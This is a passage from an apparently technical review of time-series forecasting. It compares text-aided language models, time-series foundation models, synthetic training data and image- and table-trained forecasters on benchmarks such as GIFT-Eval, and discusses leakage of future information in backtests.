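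The last condition is the most important for anyone with little data. Aligned models gained more from text when they had more training examples, because they have to learn how series and text relate from paired data. They therefore need more training data to benefit from text, not less. Cutting the numerical history to a half or a quarter of its length hardly changed the benefit of text, so these models were not using text in place of missing history.

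An aligned model may not learn to use the text at all. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) trained *Time-LLM* on a large collection of series with matching text, which improved its forecasts. But some of its scores improved further when the researchers removed the text or replaced it with text from another series. Removing or swapping the text is a useful check on any claimed benefit from text, including the gain that Qiu and colleagues found from written prompts.

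Newer language models still have trouble using ordinary text to forecast. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 of them recent events related to share prices, electricity demand and weather. The events made leading commercial models 30% better at predicting the direction of change. But most did only about as well as time-series foundation models at forecasting actual values, and the text did not make share prices predictable. Experts agreed with only 17.3% of the explanations a model gave for why an event would affect a series, because many of the links had no support.

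### How much weight to give the text

*TimeBraid* offers a way to see where text helps, because its user can adjust the influence of the text. It joins a language model to a time-series foundation model through added attention layers. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained it on 2.2 million pairs of series and text, followed by 4.9 million examples of specific tasks. It makes one forecast from the numbers and another from the numbers and text together, then mixes them:

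ŷ = (1 − λ) · ŷ_numbers + λ · ŷ_text,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the clinic example, with forecasts of 30 from the numbers and 12 from the sentence, a weight of 0.3 gives 24.6. That is a sensible compromise for vague commentary but a poor one for a confirmed closure.

The researchers varied the weight λ on nine domains of Time-MMD, which pairs public series with reports and web searches. For security, the best weight was zero. The series records monthly disaster grants, which jump after rare events, and the text covers past disasters and grant rules but not the timing of the next jump. Traffic forecasts gained little from small weights. The series is the national distance driven each month, while much of the text concerns local road counts or air travel. Forecasts for economy, agriculture and environment kept improving with larger weights. For economy and agriculture, the text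 includes trade and poultry-market reports that deal directly with the target or something that drives it. The environment result is harder to explain, since the series is New York's air quality and many of the reports cover wider areas or other states.

The length of the history mattered too. Public health, with its reports on influenza, usually benefited from larger weights, but with 128 past values the best weights for public health and traffic were small. This would be expected if text sometimes substitutes for missing history, although it conflicts with the weak effect of history length in the 2025 study.

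Text can improve TimeBraid's forecasts and still leave them less accurate than those of models that use only numbers. With text, its MSE on agriculture was 0.116 to 0.144, depending on model size, compared with 0.085 for Chronos-2 without text. On public health, its best MSE was 0.925, compared with 0.665 for TimesFM 2.5. It beat every foundation model in the comparison on energy and environment. On Context is Key, it scored 0.289 to 0.301, about the same as foundation models that were given no text.

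Wang, Pang and colleagues present the results for different weights only as a sensitivity analysis, because nobody has certified that each text was available on its forecast date.

### Text written after the forecast date

A test of past forecasts is fair only if the model receives no information published after the forecast date. Suppose a researcher tests a flu forecast made on 1 January. A February article saying that cases peaked early in January would reveal the result, so the model would appear to forecast well. A bulletin about the first week of January could do the same if the dataset files it under the week it describes instead of the day it was published.

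The same information can reach a model through its training text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes the forecast date from the later date at which the model's training text ends. Events after the forecast date affect both the outcome and the articles written between the two dates, so a model trained on those articles can learn the outcome even if it never saw the test question in training. It can do this without memorising the test series, for example from an article that describes a bad flu winter but gives no weekly counts.

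Context is Key and GIFT-Eval-CTX deliberately include information about the future to test whether a model can turn a known fact into a numerical forecast. Their scores do not measure how well the model would forecast from information available in advance.

For news, researchers try to establish when each text became public. Publication dates on web pages are often wrong, so an ordinary search with a date filter is not enough. *LEAF* uses two AI agents to check each event and keeps it only if they agree on its truth and release date. Specialists examined 500 cases and found later information in 43 without this check and in eight with it, five of which were off by one day.

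*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used a stricter rule on 17.4 million news articles whose stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029. It dated each article by when an automated crawler collected it. A crawler cannot collect a page before it exists, so this rule can exclude an article that was available in time, but it rarely admits one that was not. The exception is an edited page that the crawler records under its earlier date. The study also used only questions from after its models' training text ended.

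Filtering the search results cannot remove what a model already remembers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) therefore checks each claim in a model's written reasoning, removes those that depend on facts from after the forecast date, and has the model make its final forecast from the rest. This only works for facts the model writes down, so a remembered outcome could still influence the forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

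Another option is to test again on data newer than the language model. *TiMi* (2026) combines a time-series forecaster with LLaMA-2, which Meta released in July 2023. The paper repeats its test using only Time-MMD data from July 2023 to May 2024, and the model still beats PatchTST, which uses no text. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from LLaMA-2 remembering the data, but it could still come from Time-MMD reports published after the dates they were used to forecast.

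## Do other sources of training data work better than text?

For forecasting from numbers alone, time-series data works better than text. The single models that lead GIFT-Eval in late 2026 were trained on measured series, program-generated series, or both. Networks trained on photographs or artificial tables can also forecast, so text is not the only unrelated kind of data that transfers. One system built on a text model has reached third place on GIFT-Eval, but it starts from the forecasts of 13 time-series models.

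### How foundation models learn from pooled series

Developers pretrain time-series foundation models on other people's series, so the owner of a short series does not have to collect other series. These models process an input window much as adapted language models do, but all their layers are trained on time series. Most now use the quantile loss, so one pass gives a median forecast and a spread around it.

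The training method determines how many forecasts each series can supply. Hiding the end of a window and training the model to predict it gives only one forecast. TimesFM-3, Google's newest model, and Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, instead hide several runs of consecutive patches within a long sequence. If three patches in a row are hidden, the model has to forecast up to four patches ahead. But every later forecast in that sequence has to be made without the hidden values in its history.

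*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this loss. The Timestral models, a family of four from the French company Mistral, use two tokens for each patch in training, one holding the observed values and the other marking a position to forecast. Forecast tokens can use the history before them, but history tokens never use forecast tokens. So in a sequence of 8,192 values, cut into 256 patches of 32, every patch except the first is a forecast target and also serves as history for later patches. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in training.

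Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026 (Google Research, *TimesFM-3*). According to *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), the model has 331 million weights and was trained on more than a trillion time points from GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. That is roughly 150 million times as many numbers as the Illness dataset contains.

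The real series used for training need not come from the field being forecast. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained their larger models on five trillion points, of which 42.5% were measurements from Datadog's own computer systems, such as processor use and response times, and the rest were synthetic. In their search over mixtures with a small test model, the best one left out public series, which Goswami and colleagues (2024) had concluded were enough to train a foundation model. Even so, in June 2026 the three largest Toto models led the foundation models by CRPS rank on GIFT-Eval, which covers energy, retail and weather. Server load has about as little to do with a flu season as most text does, but records of it are time series.

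With this much data, larger networks do better. The relative MASE of Toto 2.0 on GIFT-Eval falls from 0.757 with four million weights to 0.703 with 313 million and 0.696 with 2.5 billion, though the last step uses eight times as many weights to cut the error by only 1%. Riachi and colleagues had found that larger randomly initialised networks did worse, and the contrast supports the suspicion that their runs were too short.

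### The GIFT-Eval standings

Petralia and colleagues compiled the scores below on 15 October 2026. All are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Developer | Weights | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest | Mistral | 209 million | 0.658 | 0.446 |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 256 million | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 million | 0.667 | 0.456 |
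| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 256 million | 0.687 | 0.474 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | Datadog | 2.5 billion | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| Timestral, smallest | Mistral | 5 million | 0.705 | 0.479 |

Model rankings change quickly. In The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (September 2026), t0-beta ranked third among the zero-shot models compared. A month later, eleven models in Mistral's wider table had a lower CRPS than t0-beta. The gaps at the top are also small, with Timestral's MASE only 1.4% below TimesFM-3's.

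The gap to language models is much larger. Even the smallest Timestral, with five million weights, is 30% better than the seasonal naive forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol, given only past values, barely beat that forecast, although its test used harder windows.

Leakage could inflate the foundation models' scores as well as the language models'. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models, which found that only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training collections. GIFT-Eval's own pretraining collection leaves out the test data, and the base Toto models were trained on no public series, so Toto's scores are the hardest to explain by leakage.

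### Two years of monthly data

Ebrahim and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps when the history is short, which a benchmark average doesn't show. They used 7,200 series generated from nine known processes, including seasonal patterns, sudden jumps in level and saturating growth. TimesFM-3 could not have been trained on these series, because they did not exist at the time. Each method received 24, 48, 96 or 200 values and forecast the next 12.

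TimesFM-3 was the safest choice. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods did worst with 24 monthly values, which cover only two seasonal cycles. With so little data, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing fitted non-seasonal models. TimesFM-3 uses patches of 32 values, so it received the whole history as one partly filled patch, and its seasonal forecasts must have relied mostly on pretraining.

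The advantage disappeared with four or more cycles of history, when automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. On such series, two more years of records helped more than pretraining on a trillion time points. The comparison favours ARIMA, because the data came from its own family of models and the researchers supplied the season length.

On irregular sales data with many zeros, TimesFM-3 did no better than simple rules based on past sales. It was also statistically indistinguishable from the classical methods on 101 real macroeconomic series recorded after its documented training data ended. The other four foundation models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested were less reliable than TimesFM-3, so the result does not extend to foundation models in general.

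### Series written by a program

*Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have turned to synthetic series because there are not enough public real ones. A program can generate as many as they need.

*Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simple recipe. The program picks a period p between 4 and 256, makes a pattern r of that length and a trend t, and adds them:

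x_i = t_i + r_(i mod p).

Suppose the period p is 4, the pattern is 0, 3, 1, −2, and the trend starts at 20 and rises by 0.5 a step. The series begins 20, 23.5, 22, 19.5, 22, 25.5. Each series gets a new period and pattern, so the model can't rely on the daily and weekly cycles that dominate real collections. Other generators simulate ARIMA processes, volatile markets or chaotic systems. KernelSynth, which Amazon developed for Chronos, draws random curves from Gaussian processes, a family of distributions over smooth or repeating functions.

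Petralia and colleagues explain why training on invented series can work. A forecaster that doesn't know which process f produced a history should weigh all the processes that could have:

p(future | history) = ∫ p(future | history, f) · p(f | history) df.

Suppose the generator makes only two kinds of series, flat and rising, in equal numbers. For the clinic, a flat process would give 25 patients next week and a rising one 30. If the clinic's history is three times as probable under the rising process, the ideal forecast gives that process a weight of 75% and has a mean of 28.75 patients. A network trained on enough generated series learns to approximate this calculation in one pass, without being fitted to the clinic's data. It is called a prior-data fitted network because the generator sets the prior, meaning how common each kind of process is before any data arrive.

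Text pretraining can also be seen as giving a network expectations about sequences, but nobody chose those expectations with forecasting in mind. A developer who writes a generator of synthetic time series can choose them, but may choose badly. Too much unpredictable variation in the generated series makes the model's forecast ranges too wide, and too little makes the model overconfident.

The share of synthetic data has grown, from 20% for the first TimesFM and 10% for Chronos to about a third for TiRex, a 2025 model, and 57.5% for Toto 2.0. Mistral pretrained Timestral on synthetic series alone, then trained it for far fewer steps on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. Petralia and colleagues give scores only for the finished models, so the contribution of the real data is unknown. It may be small, since they report that a version of Chronos-2 trained without real data did only slightly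 worse than the full model. Series with several related variables are harder to imitate, and *RMISC* (2026) offers a large collection of real ones to help close the gap it describes between real and synthetic series.

### How much real data can synthetic series replace?

Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Mix, Don't Pick*. They trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from random weights on one million windows of 1,024 values, drawn from 11 generators, real series, or both. They then tested every model on GIFT-Eval without further training.

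Chronos had half the CRPS with the best generator that it had with the worst. A good generator for one network could be a bad one for the other, as with exponential smoothing, which was the second-best source for Moirai and the worst for Chronos. An equal mixture of all 11 generators matched the best single generator for Moirai and beat it for Chronos, so a developer who can't test them all can reasonably use the mixture.

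The researchers then combined that mixture with real series, keeping the total at a million windows. These are the CRPS scores relative to the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over three runs:

| Real share of the windows | Moirai, small | Chronos, small |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 75% | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 0% | 0.733 | 0.899 |

For Chronos, replacing three quarters of the real windows with synthetic ones left the error almost unchanged (0.780 against 0.779). For Moirai, every mixture of real and synthetic data did better than real data alone. Error varied by around 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, which is small enough for Moirai's gains to be clear but too large to separate the Chronos mixtures from one another.

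Synthetic series seem to replace real data here in the way that advocates of text pretraining hope text can. But Nagpal and colleagues did not train on the 250,000 real windows alone, so the synthetic windows may have added nothing. Chronos clearly needed some real data, since its error was 15% higher without any. Ansari and colleagues gained nothing by starting the same kind of network from text-trained weights, but they had 84 billion real observations, so the two results don't show whether text or synthetic series would help more when real data is scarce.

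The study was also small by current standards. Its training sets had a million windows, or about a billion values, and only one combination of mixture and network had a lower MASE than the seasonal naive forecast. Timestral and TimesFM-3 perform better largely because of far larger training runs.

### A model trained on tables

TabPFN-TS relies on training data even less like time series than these models do. It forecasts with TabPFN, a network trained to predict a missing column in tables. Researchers train such networks on artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. TabPFN-TS turns each time step into a row. The clinic's table might have columns for the week number, the time of year and the patient count. The rows for known weeks are complete, and TabPFN predicts the missing count in next week's row.

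According to TS-Arena, a site that compares forecasting models, TabPFN-TS has 11 million weights and no pretraining on time series. The site reports competitive accuracy on fev-bench and the best results on GIFT-Eval among methods that use covariates. This description is undated, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, like a text-trained forecaster, TabPFN-TS learned from something other than time series, and it needs a tiny fraction of the weights. Its training also suits scarce data unusually well, because the network learned to make predictions from the rows it receives instead of relying on patterns stored from one large collection.

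### Forecasting with photographs

VisionTS, a method from 2024, forecasts with an image model that needs no training on time series. The model is a masked autoencoder, a network trained on ordinary photographs to fill in hidden parts of a picture. VisionTS cuts the series into periods and places them side by side, so that two weeks of hourly electricity demand become a grid of 24 rows and 14 columns, one column per day. It draws the grid as a grey image, with brighter squares for higher demand, and adds blank columns for the coming days. The network fills in the blank columns, and VisionTS converts their brightness back into megawatts.

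A stable daily cycle drawn this way appears as horizontal stripes. Extending the stripes to the right repeats the last few days, much as a seasonal naive forecast would, and a network that has learned to extend photographs can also continue a gradual brightening or fading. Part of the skill therefore comes from folding the series at the right period, and the user or a simple rule has to supply that period.

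VisionTS did poorly on computer-monitoring data. On BOOM, Datadog's leaderboard for such data, its MASE was 0.991, barely better than the naive forecast's 1.000 and worse than automatic ARIMA's 0.824. Its CRPS was better than ARIMA's, at 0.675 against 0.736. The first Toto model had a MASE of 0.617 and a CRPS of 0.375, but it had trained on the same kind of data. Many monitoring series probably have no steady daily cycle, in which case the folded image has no stripes for VisionTS to extend.

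An image model's ability to forecast weakens the case that text is special. The image-trained backbone that Zhou and colleagues tested had already come close to BERT's performance, though not to GPT-2's. The common factor could be training on any large body of ordered data in which nearby elements are related and patterns repeat. No experiment described so far has shown that training on text provides a benefit that training on images does not when the input is only numbers.

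### A text model in third place

The apparent counter-example is *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, in which Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues build a forecaster around Qwen3.6-27B, a frozen language model with 27 billion weights. On 25 September 2026, TeeMoE was third on GIFT-Eval by average MASE rank, in a list that includes combinations of models. TimesFM-3, the best-placed single model in their comparison, was 15th.

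TeeMoE has three LoRA adapters, for answering questions about series, forecasting directly from numbers and text, and correcting other models' forecasts. The third produced the GIFT-Eval result. It starts from a blend of 13 pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and all five sizes of Toto 2.0. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, was trained on 576,920 windows to weight eight of these models for each series. The result is then blended in fixed proportions with a ready-made combination of ten Toto and other models.

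An encoder turns the 13 forecasts into 24 input tokens for Qwen, and a decoder turns Qwen's output into a small shift:

q = q₀ + g · s · d, with |d| ≤ ½ and 0 ≤ g ≤ 1.

Here q₀ is the blended forecast for one step and quantile, s is a scale in the units of the series, d is the correction, and g shrinks the correction when the 13 models disagree. If the blend forecasts 28 patients, with s = 2, d = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the final forecast is 28.4. With s = 2, Qwen can change the forecast by at most one patient.

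The average ranks show how little of the result depends on the text model (lower is better):

| Version | Average rank on GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|
| Eight forecasters, equal weights | 31.351 |
| Eight forecasters, weighted by XGBoost | 22.629 |
| The same, blended with the ten-model combination | 20.660 |
| The same, corrected through Qwen | 19.990 |

Qwen's correction accounts for 0.67 of the 11.4 places gained in rank, or about 6%. This share is only a rough guide because ranks don't measure the size of errors. Chen and colleagues did not test a small network in place of Qwen, the control that had overturned earlier claims for language models, so even the 0.67 may not depend on anything learned from text.

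The correction needed only 4,096 new training examples, but the forecasts it corrects came from models trained on trillions of time points. The adapter that forecasts without those models has no GIFT-Eval score, because running it on the benchmark would have taken more than 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Where written information matters, most of the improvement over numerical forecasters comes from the text model. Over all the tasks in Context is Key, TeeMoE scored 0.115 (lower is better), Qwen without an adapter scored 0.151, and the blends of numerical forecasters scored between 0.283 and 0.292.

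Language-model agents that choose among forecasting tools also depend on time-series data, since their tools are usually foundation models. Another agent, from the EXAONE project, was second on the September list. *RacineCast-1*, which led GIFT-Eval in July 2026, is called agentic by its developer, Racine.ai, but it is a fixed weighted average of four forecasts, two of them from the Toto family, and no language model makes decisions when it forecasts. Agents are more useful when they can combine written facts with a numerical forecast, as MoiraiAgent did on GIFT-Eval-CTX. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a factory, where Timestral would flag an unusual pump reading and an agent would search maintenance records and shift logs for the cause.

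### Where time-series models fail

Foundation models can fail on series that a person would easily continue. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Chronos-2, Moirai and the 2024 version of Toto on SimpleTimeBench, a new benchmark of 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. All three models' forecasts tended to revert towards the historical average and to underestimate exponential growth, which is a serious fault when forecasting the start of an epidemic.

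The models also made little use of covariates. In one test, the researchers supplied a second series that was a copy of the target shifted in time, so a model could forecast almost perfectly by copying it. On random walks, Chronos-2's error relative to a forecast that repeats the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

DLinear's advantage was smaller on real data. Water levels at one gauge on the Delaware River follow those at another, 100 miles away, by about 14 hours. Adding the other gauge's readings as a covariate cut the error (MASE) of DLinear, which has only 840 weights and was trained on the river data, from 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2 improved less, from 7.16 to 6.74, so the two models ended almost level. DLinear clearly beat Chronos-2 only in an artificial test, in which the covariate contained Nvidia's future share price.

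Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several of its error measures on them by more than half, so its errors came at least partly from its training data. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examined the training data of the models it tested and judged that almost half the datasets probably follow daily or weekly cycles, which could explain failures on other patterns. A developer can fix such a gap by adding the missing kind of series to a generator, which isn't possible with a body of text. But fine-tuning on all 28 kinds at once brought only marginal gains, so more variety may not be enough. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3 or Timestral.

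Language models, by contrast, do best on clean, rule-governed series, so the two kinds of model might complement each other even without written context.

Time-series pretraining may also contribute less than the leaderboards suggest. In the classification study *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, pretrained weights beat random weights by an average of 2.58 percentage points, with average gains for the seven models ranging from 1.43 to 5.19. Pretrained weights did better in 127 of the 183 comparisons and worse in 53. The gain did not grow with model size, and the smallest of three MOMENT models benefited most. ROCKET, a classifier that applies random filters to a series and needs no pretraining, averaged 75.4% accuracy on 24 datasets, against 73.1% for the best pretrained model.

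The study did not test forecasting, and none of its seven models is among the leaders on GIFT-Eval. The closest forecasting evidence is in *QiYao-I*, where time-series pretraining lowered the error by at most 10% when the network could also train on some of the target data. Pretraining has a larger advantage when a forecaster has too little data to train on, because a network with random weights can't produce a useful forecast without training.
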